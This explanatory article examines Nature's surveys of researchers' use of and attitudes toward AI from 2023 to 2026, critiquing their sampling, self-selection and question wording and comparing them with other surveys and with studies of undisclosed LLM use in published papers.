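# Nature's surveys of researchers on the benefits and risks of AI

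## What Nature has asked researchers about AI, and how to read the answers

Journalists at Nature, a weekly scientific journal published by Springer Nature, have repeatedly surveyed researchers about artificial intelligence (AI) since February 2023. They have asked whether researchers use AI, what they expect from it and what worries them. The first survey came three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced a mass audience to generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code on request. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text.

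The best known of the surveys, "AI and science: what 1,600 researchers think", appeared in September 2023. Researchers still cite it, and Besser, Jensen and Katz (2026) call it a landmark in *How generative AI is shaping research software development and maintenance*. Nature has published at least four more since, the latest in June 2026. The surveys reached quite different groups of people, so readers need to know who answered each one to interpret its percentages.

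### A journal that is also a news outlet

Most scientists think of Nature as a place to publish research. Its editors send papers they find promising to outside experts, called peer reviewers, who examine the methods and conclusions before the editors accept or reject the work. The journal publishes more than 850 of these papers a year, along with some 3,000 pieces of news, opinion and analysis. Reporters write the news and careers articles and staff editors check them, but these articles don't need approval from peer reviewers.

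The AI surveys belong to this journalistic side, so specialists did not review them before publication as they would a scientific paper. Readers who see one cited in the press as a finding "in Nature" could easily mistake it for peer-reviewed research. The lack of peer review is no reason to dismiss the surveys. Nature published the raw answers with its September 2023 article so that others could check and rework the figures, as Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues (2024) did in *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work*.

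Nature's publisher, Springer Nature, also runs surveys, which are easy to confuse with the journal's own. In July 2026 its unit called Nature Research Intelligence released a white paper on researchers' use of AI, together with Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science. Feng (2026), in *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (roughly, "Young scientists lead 'AI-first' discovery"), puts the number of valid responses at more than 10,400, more than in any of the journalists' surveys. A year earlier, Springer Nature and the firm TBI Communications had surveyed over 1,000 researchers, as Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026) recount in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*. Springer Nature has a commercial stake in such results because it sells research content, and Feng's report on the white paper concludes that researchers need trusted content and AI tools made for research.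 The figures may still be sound, but a newsroom does not have quite the same interest in what its surveys find.

Nature's reporters also cover surveys run by other organisations. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* summarises a survey of nearly 5,000 researchers in more than 70 countries and credits it "via Nature", although the rival publisher Wiley ran it. It is easy to confuse with Nature's own survey of May 2025, which had slightly over 5,000 respondents.

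Springer Nature, Nature's publisher, ran the 2023 survey of postdocs (researchers who hold a doctorate but not yet a permanent post), and Nature's careers journalists reported the results. A research agency held ten interviews to settle the wording of the questions. The questionnaire opened in June 2023, before the September article appeared, but Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* treats the survey as Nature's own and as a sequel to the September survey.

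### The surveys, in order of publication

| Published | Respondents | Who they were and how Nature reached them | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 672 | Readers of Nature who chose to answer an online poll | Use of ChatGPT and similar tools |
| September 2023 | More than 1,600 | Recently published scientists, by email (over 40,000 invitations), and readers of the newsletter Nature Briefing | Use of AI in science, hopes and concerns |
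| October 2023 | 3,838 | Postdocs, with a questionnaire in three languages; route of invitation unclear | Working life of postdocs, including their use of AI |
| May 2025 | About 5,200 | Researchers worldwide; route of invitation unclear | AI in writing and reviewing papers, and whether to disclose it |
| 2025 | Almost 3,800 | PhD students; route of invitation unclear | Life as a PhD student, including use of AI |
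| June 2026 | 1,907 | Scientists; route of invitation unclear | Feelings about AI, its risks and its benefits for research |

The recruitment details for the September 2023 survey come from Dorta-González and colleagues. For the May 2025 survey, the subject and the total of "5,000+" come from *Nature survey on #genAI*, a notice from STM, a trade association of scholarly publishers, and Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* names the journalist, Diana Kwon. The June 2026 count comes from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds*.

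At least two of the totals exclude about two in five of the responses received. The postdoc survey drew 6,571 responses, of which 3,838 were usable. The September 2023 survey drew 2,728, of which 1,659 were left after incomplete questionnaires, responses from people no longer active in research and a few others were removed.

The six rows also cover different populations (PhD students, postdocs, published authors and readers of a magazine) who were asked different questions, so they do not form a time series. A rise or fall from one row to the next could reflect a change in scientists' behaviour, in who was answering, or in the question.

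### The reader poll of February 2023

Nature's first and simplest survey was an online questionnaire, which 672 readers filled in. About 80% of them had tried ChatGPT or a similar tool, but only 8% used one every day and another 14% several times a week. Well over half of the respondents had therefore tried a tool without becoming frequent users.

This is a striking level of curiosity about a product three months old, but it is weaker evidence of how much researchers used chatbots in their work. Respondents could have "tried" a chatbot by asking it a single idle question, so the two figures for regular use are the better guide to how much the tools had become part of their routines.

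There is also reason to doubt that four in five scientists had tried a chatbot by February. In the September survey, seven months later, a third of respondents had never used such tools at work. Use is unlikely to have stalled or fallen while the tools were spreading, so the gap probably comes from differences between the surveys. The September question was about use at work, while the February figure included anyone who had tried a tool at all. Also, most of the September respondents were probably people Nature had emailed because they had published a paper, whereas those in February had come across a poll about ChatGPT and decided to take part.

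### Who gets asked, and who answers

The February questionnaire was an *open poll*, meaning that anyone who saw it could answer. Nature has about 4 million online readers a month, but nobody knows how many noticed the poll, so we can't calculate what share took part. A survey that starts from a mailing list can have the same problem. For *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), invitations went to 18,851 addresses at the University of Michigan and to newsletters and online groups. Because recipients could pass on the link, the total number of people invited is unknown.

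A more controlled survey begins with a *sampling frame*, the list of people from which surveyors choose whom to invite. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI systems could have experiences, used a list of email addresses of authors who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2022. The answers can represent only the people in the frame. Nature's email list for September 2023 held scientists who had published in the last four months of 2022, so it left out researchers who published nothing in those months, presumably including many doctoral students and people in industry. Nature also invited newsletter readers, who did not come from that list.

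A survey's *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer. For *AI and Peer Review 2025*, the physics publisher IOP Publishing asked 30,570 researchers for their views in August 2025 and sent two reminders, and 348 answered, a rate of 1.1%. Nature's rate among the scientists it emailed in September 2023 was about 5%. That is low but ordinary for the field. Ithaka S+R contacted 90,091 American faculty members in early 2024 and received 2,459 valid responses, or 2.7%. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 6.2% of the AI researchers who received the invitation responded.

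A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer are a random selection of those invited, but usually they are not. *Self-selection* is the distortion that arises when people with certain views are more likely to answer. For example, a chemist who has just fixed her code with a chatbot might open an email about AI, while a colleague with no opinion deletes it. Besser and colleagues warn of this in their own survey at the University of Illinois, where staff with no interest in research software had little reason to answer questions about it. Nature's careers surveys may have the same problem. Research POP's *Are scientists' salaries keeping up?* (2026) describes the 3,882 people in the journal's latest survey on job satisfaction as "self-selecting participants".

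Surveyors can reduce the effect by keeping the invitation vague. The emails for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* said only that the survey had to do with AI, without mentioning consciousness or experience. This probably kept people with strong views on machine consciousness from responding in disproportionate numbers, but it could not stop people who are bored by AI in general from ignoring the invitation.

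Self-selection could also favour critics of AI. In June 2026, almost 48% of Nature's respondents felt negative about AI, and scientists annoyed by it may well have been more likely to respond by then. Without information about those who stayed silent, readers can only guess whether the survey overstates or understates enthusiasm.

The form of a question matters too. A *closed list* is a question with answers written in advance. The September 2023 survey, for instance, offered five answers on how often people used AI tools at work, from never to every day. Closed lists are quick to fill in and easy to count, but respondents can't choose a worry that is missing from the list, however many of them share it. An *open-text question* lets respondents answer in their own words, which researchers then sort into categories. Besser and colleagues, for example, collected descriptions of how people used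 generative AI for software and sorted them into four roles, including writing first drafts of code and helping with debugging. But people write down what comes to mind, so if only a few respondents mention a danger, the rest might still have considered it important if asked.

### Why a large sample can still mislead

A larger sample reduces one kind of error, the chance difference between the people surveyed and the population, but that alone doesn't make the 5,200 answers of May 2025 more trustworthy than the 672 of February 2023. If surveyors pick *n* people at random from a large population and all of them answer, the margin of error is at most about 0.98/√*n*, meaning that 95 out of 100 such surveys will fall within that distance of the true share. The margin is 3.8 percentage points for 672 people and 1.4 for 5,200. Ithaka S+R's margin of error of 2% for its full sample is what the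 formula gives for 2,459 people.

But the margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample. It does not account for the 97% of Ithaka S+R's invited faculty who did not end up in the sample, and if they differ from those who did, the true error can be many times larger than the margin.

A hypothetical survey shows how uneven response rates can distort results. Suppose it goes to 40,000 scientists, 30% of whom are keenly interested in AI. If 10% of the interested scientists reply but only 3% of the others do, the survey gets 1,200 replies from the first group and 840 from the second, an overall response rate of 5.1%. About 59% of the respondents are keenly interested in AI, nearly double the true share. Sending the same survey to 400,000 scientists would bring in 20,400 replies and shrink the margin of error to well under one point, but the estimate would still be 59% instead of 30%.

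Nature's September 2023 survey may well have overrepresented AI researchers. Of its respondents, 48% had jobs that directly involved studying or developing AI, a much larger share than one would expect in a random sample of scientists. Only 12% gave computing or information science as their field, but the gap is not proof, since researchers in other disciplines also study or develop AI.

Surveys of researchers' opinions are hard to check because no official record exists of what all scientists think. Such records do exist for vaccinations, and *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys from India with the figures on the country's vaccination portal. Both surveys overstated the share of adults who had received a first dose between May and September 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents who were not randomly sampled,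 was off by 37% on average. The smaller one, with about 2,700 respondents and a more careful design, was off by 14%.

The larger Indian survey was that inaccurate even after weighting, the standard correction, in which analysts count some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age or sex. Weighting works only for traits that someone has measured across the whole population. Analysts could weight a survey of scientists by country, discipline or career stage, at least roughly. But the trait most likely to distort a survey about AI is how much a person cares about AI, and no register of the world's researchers records that.

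## The September 2023 survey of 1,600 researchers

Most of the people who answered Nature's September 2023 survey had a professional interest in AI. Forty-eight percent studied or developed it, another 30% used it in their research, and 22% did neither, according to DailyAI's *Wissenschaftsmagazin Nature befragt 1.600 Forscher zum Thema KI* (2023). In the survey, "AI" included older machine-learning methods for analysing data as well as chatbots, so a geneticist who had used such software for a decade would have counted as a user.

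### Who answered

Accounts of the recruitment differ. Pieuvre, a French-language Canadian news site, mentions only the recently published researchers. Dorta-González and colleagues also mention the newsletter readers, which fits the numbers better. A 5% response from 40,000 authors comes to about 2,000 people, so perhaps 700 of the 2,728 responses came from newsletter readers. It is unclear how many of those 700 are in the final sample.

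Men made up 71% of the sample, and 64% of respondents worked at universities. About a third lived in Europe, a little over a quarter in Asia and a fifth in North America. Senior researchers (39%) outnumbered early-career researchers (25%). This probably lowered the figures for chatbot use, since early-career researchers used chatbots more. Overall, 17% of respondents used generative AI at work more than once a week.

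Dorta-González and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how each trait is related to use while holding the others constant. Respondents who studied or developed AI scored about 12% higher on use than those who did not, women 7% lower than men, and senior researchers 19% lower than early-career ones. The percentages refer to a score from 1 ("never") to 5 ("every day"), so a 12% increase would raise the average score of 2.3 to about 2.6, still short of the next step on the scale. The largest effect in the paper, 45% for members of government advisory groups, is based on 11 people.

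Regression, which the paper presents as a remedy for the surplus of AI enthusiasts, only partly corrects for it. Among the people who answered, it can separate the effect of working on AI from that of, say, being young, but it can't show what the 95% of emailed authors who didn't respond thought.

### How the mix of respondents shapes the totals

More than half of the respondents expected AI tools to become "very important" or "essential" to their fields within a decade (Library Learning Space, 2023). Pieuvre reports that 75% of those who used AI without developing it gave one of these two answers, compared with 42% of those who did not use it.

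A survey's total is the average of its groups' answers, weighted by group size. Pieuvre gives no figure for the respondents who developed AI, but if they answered as the users did, and *p* is the share of scientists who use or develop AI, the total is 75*p* + 42(1 − *p*) per cent, or 42 + 33*p*. In Nature's sample *p* is 0.78, so the total would be 68%. If only 40% of all scientists used or developed AI in 2023, the same opinions would give 55%, and if fewer than about 24% did, the total would fall below 50%. These adjusted totals may still be too high, because the 42% comes from non-users who were interested enough to fill in a questionnaire about AI.

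*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) provides an extreme case of the same effect. This OpenAI study surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who have signed up for a chatbot plan are bound to be more hopeful about AI than their colleagues, so the figure can't be taken as the view of scientists in general.

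The mix of respondents also matters for the question about peer review. Nature asked whether journal editors and reviewers could adequately assess papers that use AI. According to Pieuvre, about half of the respondents who had developed AI tools thought well of the reviewing, while a third of the others called it inadequate and half of them had no opinion. Reviewers of such papers need to know both AI and the discipline (astrophysics, for example), and people who know both are hard to find. Nassi-Calò (2025), in *The use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scholarly Communication*, reports instead that only 16% of researchers considered peer review *carried out by AI* adequate. That seems to be a misreading of the question, so the 16% figure is best not used.

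### The hopes and the worries

The benefits respondents chose most often were faster data processing (66%), faster computation (58%), which included calculations that had not been feasible before, and savings of time or money (55%). Irene Kaplow, a computational biologist at Duke University, told Nature that AI had let her make progress on biological questions where she previously could not.

The most common worry about AI in research, shared by 69% of respondents, was that scientists would come to rely on pattern recognition without understanding. For example, a team might train a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats much sicker patients. The model can score well by recognising that hospital's scanner, without using any information about the lungs. If the researchers look only at the score, they will announce the model as a medical advance, but it will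 fail at a third hospital.

Entrenched bias came second, with 58%. Pieuvre gives the example of medical diagnoses with a history of sexism or racism. If doctors used to miss heart disease in women, their records list many sick women as healthy, and a model trained on those records will repeat the doctors' mistakes. The mistakes may then be harder to notice, because the software appears to have no prejudices.

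About 55% of respondents thought AI would make fraud easier. A dishonest researcher could use AI to generate a photograph of an experiment that nobody ran, and a reviewer would struggle to prove it was fake. AI-written abstracts had already fooled human reviewers by 2023. Jeffrey Chuang, who studies cancer images at the Jackson Laboratory, told Nature that the main problem with AI was that it challenged existing standards of proof and truth.

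Irreproducible research, which 53% of respondents chose, can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a team randomly splits a set of tumour scans, using most of them to train a model and the rest to test it. If some patients have several scans, the same tumour can end up in both sets, which inflates the test score because the model has already been trained on that tumour. Another laboratory that tries the method on new patients will get worse results.

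Nature also asked about LLMs. Misinformation concerned 68% of respondents, plagiarism also 68%, and errors in research papers 66%. Misinformation could start with a student who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects and posts the fluent but wrong answer online, where others copy it without checking. Pu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT and generative AI are revolutionizing the scientific community*, attribute the 68% for plagiarism to a fear that AI will make copying easier to do and harder to detect. An author can steal a rival's ideas by having a chatbot reword a paragraph, and software that searches for matching phrases will find none.

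A chatbot could introduce errors into a paper through invented references or faulty analysis. Pu and colleagues point out that researchers who don't know the right statistical method can't tell whether a chatbot has chosen it. They give the example of blood pressure measured before and after patients take a drug, which calls for a test that compares each patient's two readings. If the chatbot treats the readings as coming from two different groups of people, it can miss a real effect, and the author may never find out.

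### What a tick on a list means

Respondents chose these worries from a closed list and could tick several. The four shares for research add up to 235%, so the average respondent ticked between two and three of the four. A tick shows that the respondent considered the item a likely harm of AI, but not how common or serious they expected it to be, or whether it would stop them from using the tools. A chemist who expects AI to produce one more fraudulent paper in ten thousand and another who expects it to ruin her field would both tick "fraud". More respondents ticked pattern recognition (69%) than irreproducible research (53%), but those who ticked irreproducible research may have been more worried about it.

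Many respondents saw both benefits and risks in AI. Faster data processing was chosen as a benefit by 66%, and pattern recognition without understanding was chosen as a risk by 69%, so at least 35% must have chosen both, assuming that everyone answered both questions. Pieuvre instead describes the respondents as one half with high expectations and another half that saw risks.

Graded answers contain more information. For example, Ithaka S+R asked American faculty in early 2024 how much of a barrier various problems were to their own use of generative AI. Doubts about its accuracy were a moderate or large barrier for 74% and no barrier for 4%. The 66% who cited errors in Nature's survey can't be divided this way, so the survey doesn't show how many of them would have used a chatbot anyway.

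### A survey of medical authors from the same summer

The closest comparison to Nature's survey is *Attitudes and perceptions of medical researchers towards the use of artificial intelligence* (Ng, Maduranayagam and colleagues, 2024), which covers only chatbots. In July 2023, Ng and colleagues emailed 61,560 corresponding authors (those who handle enquiries about a paper) of recent medical articles, then sent two reminders. Only people with an invitation could take part, so the survey has a clear sampling frame. It received 2,452 responses, a response rate of 4.0%, slightly below Nature's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) had a response rate of 15% and gives around 10% as the expected rate for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people.

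The emails also showed the team self-selection as it happened. Many invited authors replied that they couldn't take part because they had never used a chatbot. Ng encouraged them to answer anyway, but others in the same position presumably deleted the message. Even so, 55.5% of those who answered had never used a chatbot in research, while only a third of Nature's respondents had never used generative AI at work. The questions differ, since Nature's covered image generators and any kind of work, but one would expect fewer non-users in Nature's sample because it was full of AI specialists.

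In the survey by Ng and colleagues, 82% of the medical authors called chatbots important or very important to the future of research, compared with Nature's "more than half". Most of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Only 36% of the medical authors chose the top answer, "very important", and Nature's figure excludes anyone who chose a weaker answer. Ng and colleagues also set no time limit, whereas Nature asked about the next ten years.

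The medical authors rated each possible drawback on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which recorded how firmly they held each opinion, as Nature's tick boxes did not. Similar shares agreed that lack of understanding of how chatbots reach their answers (77%) and biased data (72%) were drawbacks, but 38% agreed strongly about the first and only 28% about the second.

Ten of the fifteen drawbacks drew between 71% and 77% agreement, though they range from privacy to researchers' resistance to new tools. This narrow range suggests that the format led many respondents to agree with any plausible criticism they were shown. A person can also strongly agree that chatbots have a flaw without being much troubled by it.

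### Which hopes and worries researchers have since measured

Some of the 2023 expectations concern effects that can be seen in the scientific literature. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed study that Nature published in 2026, is the largest attempt to measure them. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, leaving out computer science and mathematics because those fields build AI. A language model identified the papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, with results close to those of human experts. It found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. The true share is higher, because authors do not always mention AI in the abstract.

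Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years earlier. This fits the hope that AI saves time, but it is weak evidence because productive scientists with good funding may be the first to take up new methods. The team still found the gap when it compared scientists with similar early careers, but concedes that it can't fully establish cause and effect.

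The study's analysis of careers also counts people as AI scientists if they have published any paper that used AI, which makes prolific researchers more likely to qualify. If each paper had a 0.75% chance of involving AI, regardless of who wrote it, 2% of scientists with three papers would qualify and 20% of those with thirty. AI scientists would then look more productive even if AI had no effect on their output. The team's checks on researchers who publish steadily probably reduce this problem without removing it.

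*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, gives more direct evidence on whether AI saves researchers time. More than 600 scientists surveyed for the study reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a heavy demand for checking AI's output. These are the scientists' own estimates, in a study from a company that sells AI, but the need for checking supports the worry about errors that researchers expressed in 2023.

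The study of 41 million papers offers little evidence about LLMs, because most of the AI in it is older, such as neural networks that classify images. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) summarises an analysis of writing tools that covered over two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). LLM use was associated with posting up to 60% more manuscripts. Papers with complex writing used to be more likely to get published, but among LLM-assisted papers they are now less likely to be. Requarth suggests that some researchers are using polished prose to disguise weak work. This is a quality problem, and it does not prove the plagiarism or misinformation that respondents feared.

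Counts of papers and citations can't settle the four main worries about AI in research either, because they don't show whether authors understood their models or whether anyone could repeat the results. Hao and colleagues did find that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics, a harm absent from the survey's most common answers. They placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how much of that space a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. AI work clustered where data were plentiful, which leaves questions with little data at a disadvantage. Papers that built on the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, a sign that researchers were concentrating on popular results without engaging with each other's work.

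The 4.63% comes from comparing AI papers with other papers. It is often described as a shrinkage of science as a whole, including by Requarth and in the study's abstract, but under 1% of the papers were in the AI group, so the total range of topics could have stayed the same or grown.

Not every AI tool narrows research, either. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold supplied data on neglected proteins whose structure had been unknown, and after its release basic research on them rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. Early-stage drug development has not shifted towards them so far.

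## Nature's later surveys, compared with other evidence

Two careers surveys of junior researchers also covered AI. About a third of the 3,838 postdocs surveyed in 2023 used chatbots. In the 2025 survey of almost 3,800 PhD students, three-quarters thought AI tools could help students work more efficiently and 71% found it acceptable to use them. But 65% worried that AI weakens thinking, research and writing skills, and 81% did not fully trust the tools. The news digest Briefly, which takes these figures from a later Nature article, also describes the 81% as students who "distrusted the tools". This overstates the finding, because students who check a chatbot's work don't fully trust it but may still use it heavily.

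### What researchers accept and what they report doing

The May 2025 survey focused more narrowly on writing and reviewing papers. The Faculty Lounge's *Is It Okay For AI To Write Science Papers?* (2025) recounts that Nature gave respondents various scenarios to find out which uses of AI they considered ethical. Scenarios make the answers easier to interpret, because respondents asked simply whether authors may "use AI" might have very different uses in mind, from correcting punctuation to fabricating results.

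*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the 5,229 respondents accepted using AI for editing or translation under at least some conditions. The World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?* reports that about 65% accepted using AI to write all or part of a paper, while around a third thought it unethical. More than 60% rejected using AI to write the first draft of a peer review, but 57% accepted using it to help a human reviewer, for example by answering questions about the manuscript.

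Astronomers made a similar distinction in a 2026 survey by the journal Astronomy & Astrophysics, reported in *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026). They supported using AI to analyse data, debug code and polish English, but most rejected AI-generated scientific content that no human had validated. Many also wanted journals to require disclosure.

Most of Nature's respondents accepted the use of AI in preparing papers, but far fewer had used it that way themselves. According to Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026), 28% had used AI to edit a paper and about 8% had used it to write a first draft. Similar shares had used it to translate a paper or to summarise other articles for their own. The question was about research papers in general, although the World Economic Forum describes the 8% as people who used AI to write for Nature itself.

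Much of the gap between 65% and 8% could come from respondents who accept the practice but don't want to adopt it or haven't got round to it. But Academica notes that some respondents likened AI use to cheating, and researchers who know that colleagues see it that way may not want to admit to it, even in a survey.

### Checking the answers against published papers

Published papers offer a partial check on the surveys, because LLMs overuse certain words. An analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, cited by Undark, looked for unusual increases in words such as "delves" and "underscores". It found that at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024 had probably been processed with an LLM.

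In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) applied the same idea to the full text of papers in all fields. The word "additionally" appeared in 13.8% of papers in 2016, and that share never grew by more than 9% in any year up to 2022. It then grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Gray estimated the surplus by assuming that the fastest yearly growth before 2023 had continued for two more years and counting the papers above that projection. For papers containing at least two of eight marker words, including "crucial" and "pivotal", the surplus was about 730,000, or 12% of all papers published in 2024. There was no surplus of papers containing two of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow", so better coverage in the database is unlikely to be the cause.

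Gray considers 12% consistent with what researchers report in surveys, which seems fair, though the comparison is loose. Nature's 28% is a share of people, including anyone who had edited a single paper with AI, whereas Gray's 12% is a share of papers, and a paper with six authors needs only one of them to paste the text into a chatbot. The word counts also miss some use, because light corrections may leave no trace and some of the best-known marker words became rarer from spring 2024, after researchers had publicised them. The counts therefore neither contradict nor confirm the 28%. They can't be used to check the figure of 8% for researchers who had drafted a paper with AI, because the method can't distinguish drafting from editing.

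The survey's answers about disclosure differ widely from what published papers show. According to Gray, respondents who had used AI said they had left about half of that use undisclosed, which implies that they had disclosed the other half. Early-career researchers and PhD students said they had left more than three-quarters undisclosed. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for disclosures of AI use and found them in 76, about 0.1%. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. But even in that quarter, He and Bu estimate, only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it.

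Some of the twentyfold difference between one in two and one in 40 comes from how He and Bu counted. They looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect them in the cover letter or through the submission system, where readers never see them. They also concede that their detection method may mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text. Many authors may also have broken no rule by not disclosing AI use. About 70% of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined had an AI policy, usually requiring disclosure, but Gray notes that publishers increasingly exempt copyediting.

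These factors probably don't explain all of the difference. Gray found visible disclosures in only 1,551 of some 2.6 million articles from 2024 in another database, Web of Science, or about 0.06%. Nature's respondents may have been unusually careful to disclose, or they may have remembered disclosing more often than they did.

He and Bu suggest that authors don't declare their use of AI because they fear stricter scrutiny or damage to their reputation. Times Higher Education put this explanation in the headline of its article, *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). An experiment described by Mirończuk suggests that the fear is reasonable. In it, 402 Americans judged it less morally acceptable for a researcher to delegate part of a study to a language model than to a PhD student, and they expected the model's results to be less accurate. The participants were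 members of the public, and journal editors might react differently.

If stigma is the cause, people should hide drafting more than editing, and there is some sign that they do. In a small sample of disclosures that Gray cites, about 80% of authors declared proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% declared generating text, a ratio of 23 to 1. In Nature's survey, the ratio of people who had edited with AI to those who had drafted with it was only 3.5 to 1. Respondents may have been more open in the survey than authors are in print, but those who hide drafting from journals may also have hidden it in the survey, so the 8% is best read as a minimum.

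### The mood in June 2026

A year later, Nature asked scientists how they felt about AI. Of 1,907 scientists, almost 48% felt negative, 30% positive and 22% neutral, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Asked about using tools such as LLMs to analyse data and scientific literature, 63% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

A quarter of respondents used AI for research daily, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never did. If everyone answered the questions about both use and risk, at least 29% of the sample used AI at least monthly despite seeing more risk than benefit in using it for data and literature. Competition is a likely reason, since nearly 60% believed they would fall behind without AI. Alexander Gibson, a PhD candidate at the Queensland University of Technology, told Nature that researchers who want to "stay in the fight" have no choice but to adopt some tools, particularly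 LLMs. A scientist might prefer that nobody used these tools and still use one, because abstaining alone would leave her with fewer papers and grants while her rivals carried on.

If the 1,907 respondents were a random sample of scientists, the true share with negative feelings would probably be within about 2.2 percentage points of 48%. But it is unclear how Nature found them, and modest self-selection could reverse the result.

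Out of every 100 respondents, 48 were negative about AI, 30 positive and 22 neutral. If researchers with negative views were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, each negative answer should count as half, which leaves 24 + 30 + 22 = 76. The true shares would then be about 32% negative (24/76), 39% positive (30/76) and 29% neutral (22/76), so scientists as a whole would be more favourable than unfavourable.

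Negative researchers would no longer outnumber positive ones if they were only 1.6 times as likely as the rest to answer, for example if 4% of them responded and 2.5% of the rest did. Self-selection could also have made negative feeling look less common than it is. If positive researchers were twice as likely as the rest to answer, the true shares would be about 56% negative and 18% positive.

Surveyors can check for such a bias when they know whom they invited, which they don't in an open poll. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had written 121,640 recent preprints to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from their own papers. Only 6,749 did so, roughly one for every 18 preprints. The team found no systematic difference between respondents and non-respondents in any trait it could observe, and the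 respondents' mix of research topics closely matched that of all the preprints. Respondents may still have differed in their enthusiasm for AI, but these results make a badly skewed sample less likely.

Surveys of the American public also find more negative views of AI than positive ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found this result in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Nature's respondents look more favourable, but they answered a different question, and the wording of a middle answer can affect how many people choose it.

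### Other surveys of scientists in 2026

Four other organisations published surveys of scientists in 2026, with results that sound much more cheerful. Three of them have a commercial interest in AI:

- Springer Nature, the publisher behind the July white paper, is developing AI tools for researchers, which its chief product officer promotes in the press release on its survey, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026).
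- Google, which sells access to its Gemini models, employs most of the team behind Codreanu and colleagues' study.
- OpenAI employs two of the three authors of Liao and colleagues' study and pays the third as a contractor. It hopes to bring up to 200,000 researchers into the free ChatGPT plan whose users it surveyed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

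The fourth survey, reported in the Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026), comes from a learned society that doesn't sell AI. The society publishes journals and has to deal with AI-written submissions, which if anything gives it a reason to be cautious about AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
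| Nature, June 2026 | 1,907 scientists | Feelings about AI in general | 30% positive, 48% negative |
| Springer Nature | 10,480 researchers in 117 countries or economies | Use of AI for gathering information and editing | Nearly 50% frequent |
| Google | 637 scientists | Use of AI in research | Nearly half daily |
| OpenAI | 250 users of its academic plan | When a discovery now ten years away would arrive with AI | 98% sooner |
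| Microbiology Society | 63 microbiologists | Expected effect of AI on their own research | 73% positive, 8% negative |

One person could give all of these answers without contradiction. A chemist might use a chatbot daily, find that it helps her own work and expect it to speed up discoveries, yet feel negative about AI because fake papers are flooding her field. Nature's June survey gives a sense of how much the answers depend on the question, because the same respondents answered each one. Only 31% thought AI was currently harming scientific research, but 48% felt negative about AI and 63% saw more risk than benefit in using it for data and literature.

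The OpenAI question was especially easy to answer favourably. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how much sooner it would come with AI, so the 98% includes people who expected to save only a few months. Fewer, 72%, expected to save at least three years. Nature instead asked about AI's present effect on research, which 23% called positive. A scientist can expect AI to speed up discovery over a decade and still think it is doing more harm than good today.

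Questions about use are easier to compare, and the answers suggest that the surveys also reached different kinds of people. In Nature's survey, 34% of respondents never used AI for research, whereas Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that only 7% of Google's respondents used it rarely or never. Both questions covered AI broadly, so wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Google recruited its scientists through online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may have been overrepresented there. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) reports that Google's respondents were also all from the United States or the United Kingdom.

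Among the microbiologists, 79% used AI in their research, which puts them between the two. But there were only 63 respondents, so the margin of error would be about 12 points even for a random sample, and the 8% who expected a negative effect were five people.

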